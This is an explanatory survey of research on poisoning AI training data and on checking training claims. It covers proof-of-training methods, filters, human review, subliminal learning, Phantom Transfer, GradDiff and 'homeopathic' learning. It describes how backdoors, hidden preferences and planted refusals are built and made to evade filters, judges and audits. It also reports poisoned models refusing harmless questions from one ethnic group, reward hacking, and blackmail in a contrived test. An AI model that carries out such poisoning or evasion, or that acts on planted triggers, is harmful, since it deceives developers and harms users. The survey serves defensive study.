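A supplier can sign a false statement about its training data, so researchers have looked for ways to check the statement against the model. One is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour on a record whether the record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that such a guess is not proof because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without the record in its training data. A data owner can get stronger evidence by planting a randomly chosen marker in the data before publishing it. If the model's behaviour shows much more familiarity with that marker than with equally random, unpublished ones, the model was almost certainly trained on it. This test can show that the owner's data was used, but it cannot rule out the use of other data.

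In an older proposal, proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training so that an auditor can repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Other researchers found ways to forge these records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a model could then seem both to have trained and not to have trained on the same example.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made such forgery harder by tying the training run to a hash of the data. Before training, the developer computes a seed

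$$s = H\big(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n \,\|\, r\big)$$

where H is a hash function, h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the n training examples, ‖ means joining strings end to end, and r is a short random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed and so an unrelated order. A developer who later names a slightly different dataset would therefore be claiming an order that does not fit the saved checkpoints.

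To check the fit, the auditor uses the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, an effect that then fades. For an example d and a checkpoint with weights W, the researchers measured

$$M(d, W) = \big(\text{average loss on held-out examples}\big) - \big(\text{loss on } d\big)$$

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, sampling 1% of the examples was enough to expose invented checkpoints and flag examples the developer had skipped. These tests took an estimated 1.3% of the computation used for the original training.

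The method is much weaker at finding data that the developer secretly added, because the auditor cannot test undisclosed examples. Repeating a suspicious stretch of training can reveal additions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a modest amount of data added to a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method could not yet detect inserted backdoors. These limits are serious for anyone worried about a few hundred poisoned documents.

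Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, went some way towards closing it. Their software records every training step, with a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to see whether the declared data really produces the recorded change. If a trainer falsified k steps and these repeats were the only check, the chance of catching at least one would be

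$$1 - 0.99^k$$

or about 63% for 100 falsified steps and over 99% for 500. In tests that spread the changes evenly through the run, the system caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time at the amounts earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The guarantee depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the recording program, which Liu and Sharma protect by scrambling its code. They call that an engineering assumption.

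These checks need an auditor with access to at least some of the training run, and companies may refuse that access. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for it, because they let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. Proving a whole training run this way is still far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image model. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take more than six months. Instead of proving the training run, the developer in Liang and colleagues' method commits to a fixed model, lets the auditor choose test questions, and then proves how the model scored. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds. The proof does not show which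 data the developer used, and a backdoor would go undetected unless the auditor's questions contained the trigger.

Specialised hardware can also confirm which program ran on which data, and *PAL*M* (2026) extends this approach to large generative models. *OVIG* (2026) describes such hardware as an incomplete safeguard because it has its own weaknesses. It also says that cryptographic proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Proofs of training are therefore much further from everyday use than signatures. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certified runs, but their largest test model is small by commercial standards.

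Most of these methods are designed to catch a developer who lies about the data. An honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web text would pass, because the poisoned documents were in the declared dataset. The record would become useful later if somebody identified the poisoned documents. Liu and Sharma's certificates let an auditor check whether a particular example was in the training data, so the developer could find out which models had been trained on those documents.

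## Can filters or human reviewers find the tampered records?

Developers mostly rely on filters to find poisoned records. A filter is a program that scores how suspicious each record looks and flags those above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned records it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean records it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

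Filters detect side effects of poisoning, such as an overused phrase, not malice itself. Any one filter therefore misses poison that lacks the side effect it checks for.

### Unusual words and unusual losses

The simplest filters count words. Suppose 50 of the imagined hospital's records contain the same odd phrase and all 50 have the diagnosis "healthy", although only 30% of the hospital's patients are healthy. The probability of this by chance is 0.3⁵⁰, or less than one in 10²⁶, so a program that compares every phrase with every diagnosis would easily find it. The program would also flag phrases like "routine check-up", which are legitimately associated with good health, so somebody would still have to read the list. A word count works only if the poisoned records share wording that is rare elsewhere or goes with one label far too often. Attackers can avoid such wording, and *The Ultimate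 Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) tested triggers that consist of a writing style instead of particular words.

Other filters use the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the recorded answer. A false diagnosis should have a high loss, at least until the model memorises it, so some filters discard the records with the highest losses. Others discard the records with the lowest losses, because a trigger is an easy clue and models often learn backdoored records faster than clean ones.

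A filter that treats the wrong end of the loss range as suspicious can be worse than no filter. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) took an image dataset in which an attacker had switched some labels and applied a filter that treats low early loss as suspicious. Of the images the filter selected as clean from the affected class, 69% were clean, whereas a random selection would have been 83% clean. The switched labels presumably produced high losses, which this filter treats as a sign that an image is clean.

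Poisoned records can also have ordinary losses. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject or from a chosen group. In one demonstration, with 1% of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian. To test whether a loss filter would remove the poison, the researchers trained Llama-7B, an older Meta model, on 10,000 records, 1% of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest losses. This removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the records at random would have. The 52 remaining poisoned records made up 1.04% of the smaller set, a slightly larger share than before.

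Al Mamun and colleagues think this happened because the model had already learned to refuse some questions during earlier safety training. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. A refusal to which the model already gives a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, while an answer with a probability of 0.01% has a loss of 9.2. A filter that discards high-loss records therefore catches poisoned ones only if the model finds their answers unlikely.

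A developer who suspected this particular attack could find the poisoned records much more easily by searching for refusals. The researchers' main training set included 300 genuine safety refusals, so with 100 poisoned ones added, the search would return about 400 records, which one person could read in a day or two.

### Patterns inside the model

A model converts each record into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and computes its answer from them. Records that the model treats alike get similar numbers. If the model has learned a backdoor, the trigger may stand out in these numbers even when it is hard to see in the raw data.

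Activation clustering takes all the records with one label, divides their representations into two groups, and flags the smaller group. It works only if the poisoned records form a distinct minority. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four image backdoors. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4%. The other three succeeded about 90% of the time or more, and the method changed their success rates by less than one percentage point. Without further checks, it also flags part of every clean class, because untampered records, such as ordinary photographs of birds, will divide into two groups as well.

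Nearest-neighbour filters flag a record when its label differs from those of the records most similar to it. In the hospital, such a filter might catch a record labelled "healthy" when patients with nearly identical symptoms were diagnosed with pneumonia. It would not catch poisoned records whose labels match those of their neighbours.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a filter based on the direction in which representations vary most. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, the developer then averages the representations, subtracts that average from each one, and finds the direction v along which the results are most spread out. The outlier score of record i is

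$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where R(xᵢ) is the record's representation and R̂ is the average. Suppose that, measured along v, 95 clean records all lie at 0 and five poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean record scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25. The developer removes the highest scorers and trains a new model on the rest.

This works when the shared trigger pulls the poisoned records far enough in the same direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores will separate the two groups almost completely if

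$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the μ's are the two groups' average representations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label. If 5% are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If 0.01% are poisoned, they must be about 245σ apart. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the filter may work at smaller distances. Still, the dependence on ε is bad news for defenders. The strength of a backdoor with a rare trigger seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned records, while this filter depends on their share. Adding clean data could therefore make the poison harder to find without making it much weaker.

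The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The team tested large shares of poisoned data, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000. The filter often removed every poisoned image. In the worst of the main results it missed 57 of 250, but retraining on the filtered data still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The filter also removes a lot of clean data. The developer has to guess the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a correct guess of 250, it would discard 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. The retrained models were still about as accurate as before.

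The method needs adjusting for other kinds of data. For computer code, *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough, and combined the scores along ten directions. Results for text can be much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean records from a set of maths problems. These detectors use learned representations in other ways, and in most configurations they caught none of the poisoned records.

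### Using a language model as the reviewer

A developer can also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or screens text, to read each record and decide whether to keep it. Some judges can screen images too. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4o to accept or reject images that contained a hidden logo, based on their quality, whether they matched their captions, and whether they looked manipulated.

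An LLM judge can detect tampering only when something in the record itself is visibly wrong. It might catch a single document of gibberish or one absurd treatment recommendation, even though neither would form a group or repeat a phrase. But a judge that reads records one at a time cannot detect that 50 of them share a phrase, or verify whether patient 13 really had pneumonia. It is also poorly suited to detecting attacks such as Phantom Transfer, in which every record looks harmless.

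### How many flags are false alarms?

If poisoned records are rare enough, even a filter with good error rates can flag so many clean records that reviewers have little hope of finding the poisoned ones among them. The table applies a hypothetical filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% to two data sets. One is a large web data set with 250 poisoned records, the number that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, and the other is a small fine-tuning set with 100.

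| | Web data set | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Total records | 260 million | 10,000 |
| Poisoned records | 250 | 100 |
| Poisoned records flagged | 225 | 90 |
| Clean records flagged | about 2.6 million | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1 in 11,600 | almost half |
| Records to read at random for a 95% chance of meeting a poisoned one | about 3.1 million | about 300 |
| Flagged records to read for the same chance | about 35,000 | 5 |

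The reading figures come from the probability of meeting at least one poisoned record among n, when a share p of the pile is poisoned:

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

At one record a minute, one person would need about 26 working years to read 3.1 million records. Reading only the flagged records would take 14 or 15 weeks, but the reader would still have to recognise a poisoned record when they saw it.

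Counting the flags would not show whether anyone had tampered with the web data either. A clean set would also produce about 2.6 million flags, give or take 1,600 by chance, so the extra 225 would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. In the fine-tuning set, the filter would flag 189 records, compared with about 100 expected from clean data. That difference is far too large to be chance, provided the developer knows the filter's false positive rate accurately.

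A developer who only wants to protect the model can discard everything the filter flags without reading it. In the web example, this would remove 1% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned records, well below the 100 that were too few to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The filter can thus help prevent an attack even if it is nearly useless for finding out whether one took place. But it would not stop an attacker who expected the filter and planted ten times as many records.

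### The sample that has to be clean

Many filters check suspect records against a sample that the developer trusts. Without such a sample, a filter has to estimate from the suspect data what normal records look like, and any tampered records in that data skew the estimate.

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences with some poisoned images in the trusted sample. One was a detector that looks for traces of triggers in the fine detail of images. With 100 clean images for comparison, it caught 99.95% of the poisoned images. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%, far below the 50% that a coin toss would catch. Another defence, which tries to remove a backdoor from a finished model, reduced the attack's success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images. When eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the rate was 82%.

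The chance of such contamination depends on where the sample comes from. A developer who draws 100 records at random from a set that is 1% poisoned has a 63% chance of drawing at least one poisoned record. For the web data set, with 250 poisoned records among 260 million, the chance is about 0.01%. A random sample is therefore a reasonable basis for filtering web data against a rare backdoor, but a bad one for filtering a small data set from a doubtful supplier.

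Zeng and colleagues' own solution, Meta-Sift, searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. It relies on clean records resembling each other more than they resemble poisoned ones. In tests with a wide range of attacks, every sample it selected was clean.

Han and colleagues cite the single poisoned image as a reason to avoid relying on a large sample that is merely presumed clean. Their method, SAGE, uses a small sample of verified examples that includes some poison. By default it has 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, plus two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. For each remaining image i, SAGE estimates the probability of poisoning as a weighted average over the verified images j:

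$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two images' representations, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ (unrelated to the outlier score above) gives the most similar images more influence on the estimate. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then gets about 13.5 times the weight of a clean one, and the estimate is 27/(27 + 20), or 0.57. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

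On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, SAGE found at least 480 on average for each of three attacks that alter images slightly without changing their labels. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. Its true positive rate was therefore at least 96% and its false positive rate roughly 0.5% to 1%, a little better than the filter assumed in the table. After the removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. SAGE did less well on a data set with 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. It also did less well against four backdoors, whose success rates fell from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

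SAGE still depends on correct verification. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned image among the 20 supposedly clean ones would distort its results, but they did not test by how much. Someone must also have found two poisoned records before using the method. If 1% of the records are poisoned, an expert would have to examine about 200 on average to come across two, and would have to recognise both. The method therefore seems best suited to cleaning up after an incident, when investigators have found some of the poisoned records and want to find the rest.

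### Attackers who know about the filter

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to get past the filter in question, which can make a filter look more effective than it is. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters, including ones based on loss, nearest neighbours and distance from the average of a class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but attacks they designed with the filters in mind got past all five. With 3% poisoned data added, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative from 12% to 29%.

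Anomaly filters can miss tampered records partly because they are designed to find isolated accidents, while an attacker can coordinate the changes. If several similar tampered records sit close together, none of them looks isolated to a nearest-neighbour filter. Tampered records also need not have a high loss, because the model used to calculate the loss was trained on them too.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker generous advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. They also used simple classifiers and noted that a human expert might still find the poisoned records odd. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about today's language models. Their point about testing still holds, though: a high detection rate against attackers who ignored a filter does not show how well the filter would work against an attacker who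 studied it. Eight years later, Han and colleagues described ways an attacker might adapt to SAGE but left testing them to future work.

### What human reviewers caught

When filters fail, people can check the data instead. Zeng and colleagues tested how well people do this by recruiting 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. The researchers prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different method for each. Three of the professionals inspected each set. They saw every image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and whether the label fitted.

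Reviewers' success depended almost entirely on whether the attacker had changed the labels. They caught 92% of the poisoned images when only the label was wrong, and 89% when both the label and the image had been changed. They missed over 86% when the attacker had altered the image slightly and left a correct label, which is close to what random guessing would give. They also wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images.

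That false positive rate matters as much as the misses. In the fine-tuning set of 10,000 records, reviewers with these error rates would catch about 90 of the 100 wrongly labelled records, as many as the assumed filter, but would also flag about 900 clean ones, compared with the filter's 99. If the poisoned records are correctly labelled, a reader who recognises 14% of them would have to read about 2,100 random records, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of catching one.

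These figures come from tiny photographs of things like cars and frogs, where anyone can see that a label is wrong. A false diagnosis is harder to spot, because a reviewer would need medical training and might need to examine the patient. For text, *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* asked people to judge 200 poisoned and 200 clean passages, and found that style triggers could be made harder to notice and still work. Unlike reviewers of real data, these readers knew they were looking for outliers and had a sample in which half the passages were poisoned.

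Reviewers may also see the effects of poisoning later, in the model's output. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks without telling them that the study was about poisoning. Ten used a poisoned tool that writes code from a description, ten used a poisoned tool that completes code as they type, and ten had no AI tool. Depending on the task, 70% to 90% of those whose tool wrote code from a description used its insecure suggestion. With the completion tool, 30% to 40% did, partly because those developers had often already copied code from the web.

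Participants without a tool also wrote insecure code, so the poisoning explains only part of the results. On a database task, 90% of them did, the same as in the group with the code-writing tool. On a network task, 20% did, compared with 70% of those with the tool. Expertise did not clearly help. Of the 12 security specialists in the sample, eight had a poisoned tool, and none of those eight chose a secure encryption key. Several participants said they had concentrated on getting the code to work, and one blamed the time limit.

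They might have done better if asked to look for flaws, but a separate survey by Oh and colleagues suggests that many people would still miss them. The researchers showed 238 people, mostly computer science students, two pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable. About 41% found the flaw in one, 18% found the flaw in the other, and 8% found both.

None of these experiments tested managers, and no others appear to have done so. The participants were data labellers, developers, students and paid annotators. The labellers' results suggest that managers could spot many plainly false labels in a subject they know. They give no reason to expect managers to do better than professional reviewers when the tampered records have correct labels.

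## Can data be tampered with when every single record looks harmless?

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them comes to prefer owls too, although none of the records mentions an animal. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, writes in its summary that data which looks completely benign can also pass on misalignment, a tendency to act against people's intentions.

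Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. It is a common way to build models, and developers often filter the teacher's answers first to keep bad traits out of the student. In the owl example, a filter that reads one record at a time would find nothing to remove.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Suppose a model has only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its output on number sequences is w₁ + w₂, and the strength of its preference for owls is w₂. Somebody creates the teacher by raising w₂ to 1, which also raises its output on number sequences to 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains to match that output. Since both parameters affect the output equally, training raises them by the same amount until each reaches 0.5 and the student's output matches the teacher's. The student's preference for owls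 has risen to 0.5 without any training on owls.

If the student had a different design, with an output of w₁ − w₂, training would match its output to the teacher's by moving w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to −0.5. This would weaken its preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that when teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small training step to imitate the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

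In their experiments, the effect occurred only when the two models shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that students inherit the trait only sometimes, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Clarke and colleagues did pass on a trait by fine-tuning all of a small model's parameters, but in most runs it vanished later in training. They also cite an earlier finding that the trait hardly passes on if a quarter of the data comes from a teacher without it. On this evidence, an attacker would need to know which model the victim had started from and supply nearly all of the fine-tuning data.

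### Phantom Transfer

In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues introduced an attack that does not require a shared base model (*Phantom Transfer*, since revised). They replaced the number sequences with ordinary questions and answers, starting from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions of the kind developers use to teach a model to follow requests. A teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered them briefly while under a hidden instruction to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

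The researchers then deleted answers that might give the target away. They removed every answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns, which for the United Kingdom included "Parliament" and "sterling". An LLM judge also rated each remaining answer three times, and they removed any in which it detected even slightly favourable sentiment. The result looks like a data set for teaching a model to be brief. In the pro-UK version, a request to explain what an API is gets the answer "A software intermediary."

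The team fine-tuned four main student models on these sets: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and the open model OLMo-2-13B. They asked each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean, brief answers almost never did. Preferences passed from one company's model to another's. After training on poisoned answers from Google's Gemma, with a random tenth of the records removed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%.

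The effect varied by model. In tests on three more student models, the rate for Reagan was 96% in Qwen3-14B but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B. GPT-4.1 also failed as a teacher model for Stalin, perhaps because it would not adopt the persona.

Nobody yet knows what in the data carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, all large models learn similar associations between subjects and turns of phrase. For example, a list of party supplies in the pro-UK set includes "bin liners", the British term. Answers to open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, carried the preference much better. With 5,000 such answers, Gemma named the target over 50% of the time, compared with under 20% for answers to moderately open-ended requests.

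Readers of an earlier version suspected a simpler explanation, that the filters had missed fairly obvious hints. The pro-Stalin set, for example, contained a lot about "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. The team tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, and concluded that it seems to be wrong. One of their later experiments points the same way. They shifted the teacher's internal representations towards the target, which produced answers that openly favoured it, and they left those answers unfiltered. In most cases, students trained on these answers named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. The researchers called this result confusing.

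### Eleven defences and three audits

Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defences, although one of these, removing 10% of the records at random, serves as a comparison. To check that their filters were reasonable, they first tried them on other attacks. A word-frequency filter and an LLM judge both caught every record in an ordinary backdoor data set marked by the odd word "BadMagick". When told what to look for, the judge also caught every poisoned record in four subtler data sets.

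On the Phantom Transfer records, the word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.4% and the judge 0.1% to 5.8%. These ranges include versions that were given information about the attack, such as a judge that had a description of it, the names of the target and the teacher, and sample answers. Without such information, the filter flagged 3.6% of clean records and the judge 7.8%, so a flag was almost useless as evidence that a record was poisoned.

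The judge, GPT-5.1-mini, was the same model the researchers had used to screen the data when preparing it, so anything it would readily object to had already been removed. This makes its poor performance less surprising. A real attacker could screen the data in the same way, but would have to guess which judge the defender would use. These results do not show how a different or stronger judge would have performed.

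For each defence, the table gives the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that named the target. Tran and colleagues developed the spectral filter.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Spectral filter | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 72% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 78% | 56% |
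| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 65% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, and the high cost of training limited the team's statistical tests, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, paraphrasing had more effect than the paper suggests when it calls the reductions marginal. Having another model reword every answer cut the rate from 58% to 36%, averaged over both GPT models and all four targets. That is a poor defence, since a clean model scores close to zero, but it suggests that some of the signal was in the exact wording.

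The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples of clean data and of all four kinds of poison, an advantage that no real defender would have. They then discarded every record that it did not label clean. The classifier chose the right label about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is almost no help in judging a single record. Over 1,000 records, though, it would mean about 300 correct labels instead of 200, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 25, so the records do contain faint traces of the poison.

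The attack also needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the attack depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors. From the hospital example, we would expect this for a general preference without a trigger. In most of the experiments, every record was poisoned, so the attacker would have to be someone like a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning set, or the owner of a model that others use as a teacher.

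Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, meant to make the student favour Catholicism only when the user's prompt mentions Reagan. Half of its 50,000 records were clean. All four students named Catholicism more often when a prompt contained the trigger, and the preference persisted despite both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Using Catholicism as the trigger for favouring Reagan worked much less well.

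After training, the team audited some of the finished models in three ways. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being audited and another judges the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting it continue gave mixed results. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked best. A judge flagged the answers as suspicious in 100% of the evaluations of models with the standard attack, and in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model.

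That 30% is a serious problem for anyone using such an audit to screen models. If the audit flagged every poisoned model and 30% of clean ones, and one model in 100 were poisoned, about 30 of every 31 flagged models would be clean. The questions were also very close to the ones the researchers used to measure the attack's success. An auditor who had not guessed that the planted trait was a favourite might have asked about something else. Direct questions and prepared openings both did substantially worse on the backdoored models.

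How far this applies to other data is uncertain. The researchers tested only short answers and only preferences. They did not, for example, try to lower the quality of a model's code. Longer answers would give a teacher more room for telltale phrasing, but would also give a filter more text to examine. The records looked harmless to the researchers, who did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern across many of them.

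### Looking at the whole set at once

A reviewer who reads many records together might notice tampering that nobody could see in a single record. Dur, one of the three lead researchers, described an informal test of this in an online comment. He gave Claude, Anthropic's model, three poisoned data sets, told it that they were meant to make a model concise and might be poisoned, and asked what the poison was. Claude recognised that the pro-Stalin set favoured Russia and opposed Western values. But it mistook the set that favoured New York City for an attempt to make models invent facts, and the pro-UK set for an attempt to make them worse at design tasks. Someone else had already identified the poison in all three sets in an experiment, so these were not especially hard cases.

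In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, presented a more systematic method called GradDiff, which compares gradients. Tested on Phantom Transfer's poisoned and clean data sets, GradDiff identified the planted traits without advance information about them. A record's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters, so it reflects what the model would learn from the record and not just what the text appears to be about.

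Some simple statistics explain why such a comparison can succeed where filters fail. Suppose each poisoned record pushes the model towards the target by a small amount μ, and the record's ordinary content adds random pushes with a standard deviation of σ. In the average of n records, the push towards the target is still μ, but the random part shrinks to σ/√n. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

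If μ is a twentieth of σ, the ratio is 0.05 for one record, which is far too small to detect, but about 3.2 for 4,000 records, which is easy to detect. The calculation assumes that we can subtract what the model would have learned from the records without the tampering, and the researchers needed clean data for that comparison.

According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, each of 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart, and the same Gemma model was both teacher and student. GradDiff labelled the four sets British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. The summary adds that the methods were expensive to run and may be difficult to apply to the largest models.

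A company buying data will not have clean twins to compare it with. If it did, it could train on those instead. The closest substitute would be to have a trusted model answer the same requests, but the comparison would also pick up the many innocent differences between the two models. GradDiff casts doubt on the idea that this poison leaves no trace, but it does not yet give buyers a practical way to find it.

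Filters have similar trouble with traits that nobody planted. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three traits that a version of the company's Gemini model had picked up in fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers found that removing the training examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly badly. An unexplained trait in a model trained on another model's answers is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

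### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

Even a test of the whole data set can mislead if the developer later combines that set with other data. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues described poisoned records that had little or no effect on their own but planted a backdoor when mixed with clean ones. They called this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

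In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so none of the records contained a word of German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the instruction about German. The student now answered 72.0% of questions from Michael in German, and still none of those from anyone else. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the extra training time does not explain the change.

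The researchers explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned record has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let u be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task, and v the part it attributes to the trigger. The n_p poisoned records show the trait, so training pushes u + v towards 1. The n_c clean records contain the task without the trait, so they push u towards 0. Training also holds the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues represent that pull as a imaginary records with only the task and c with only the trigger, none of which shows the trait. The student then minimises

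$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

where q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean records resemble the poisoned ones. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which means that

$$n_p(1-u-v) = (a + q\,n_c)\,u = c\,v$$

and solving for v gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The task takes up nearly the whole record and the trigger is a single name, so the researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, with illustrative values of 50 and 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned records and no clean ones, v is 0.03 and u is 0.96. The student has learned the trait, but the trait is linked to number lists, so nobody notices it in conversation. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records, with q at 1, forces u almost to zero, because those lists do not show the trait. Only the trigger can then explain the trait, so v rises to 0.76. If the clean records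 are about something unrelated, q is 0 and v stays at 0.03.

The researchers chose those constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model. The model does predict the general pattern. When the researchers removed the names from all the records, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also brought the rate to 0%. But the model cannot explain why a small Gemma student learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

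The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model on 600 answers to requests from a user called Michael, each giving a real but obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. Each answer looks harmless, but the student sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 current bird names in answers to other users, the figure rose to 71.9%, although the LLM judge that measured this was lenient.

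The experiment closest to a safety concern involved reward hacking, which means passing a task's grading test without properly doing the task. Developers sometimes train a model on such examples with an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, called an inoculation prompt, hoping the model will behave well without it. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were of this kind and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

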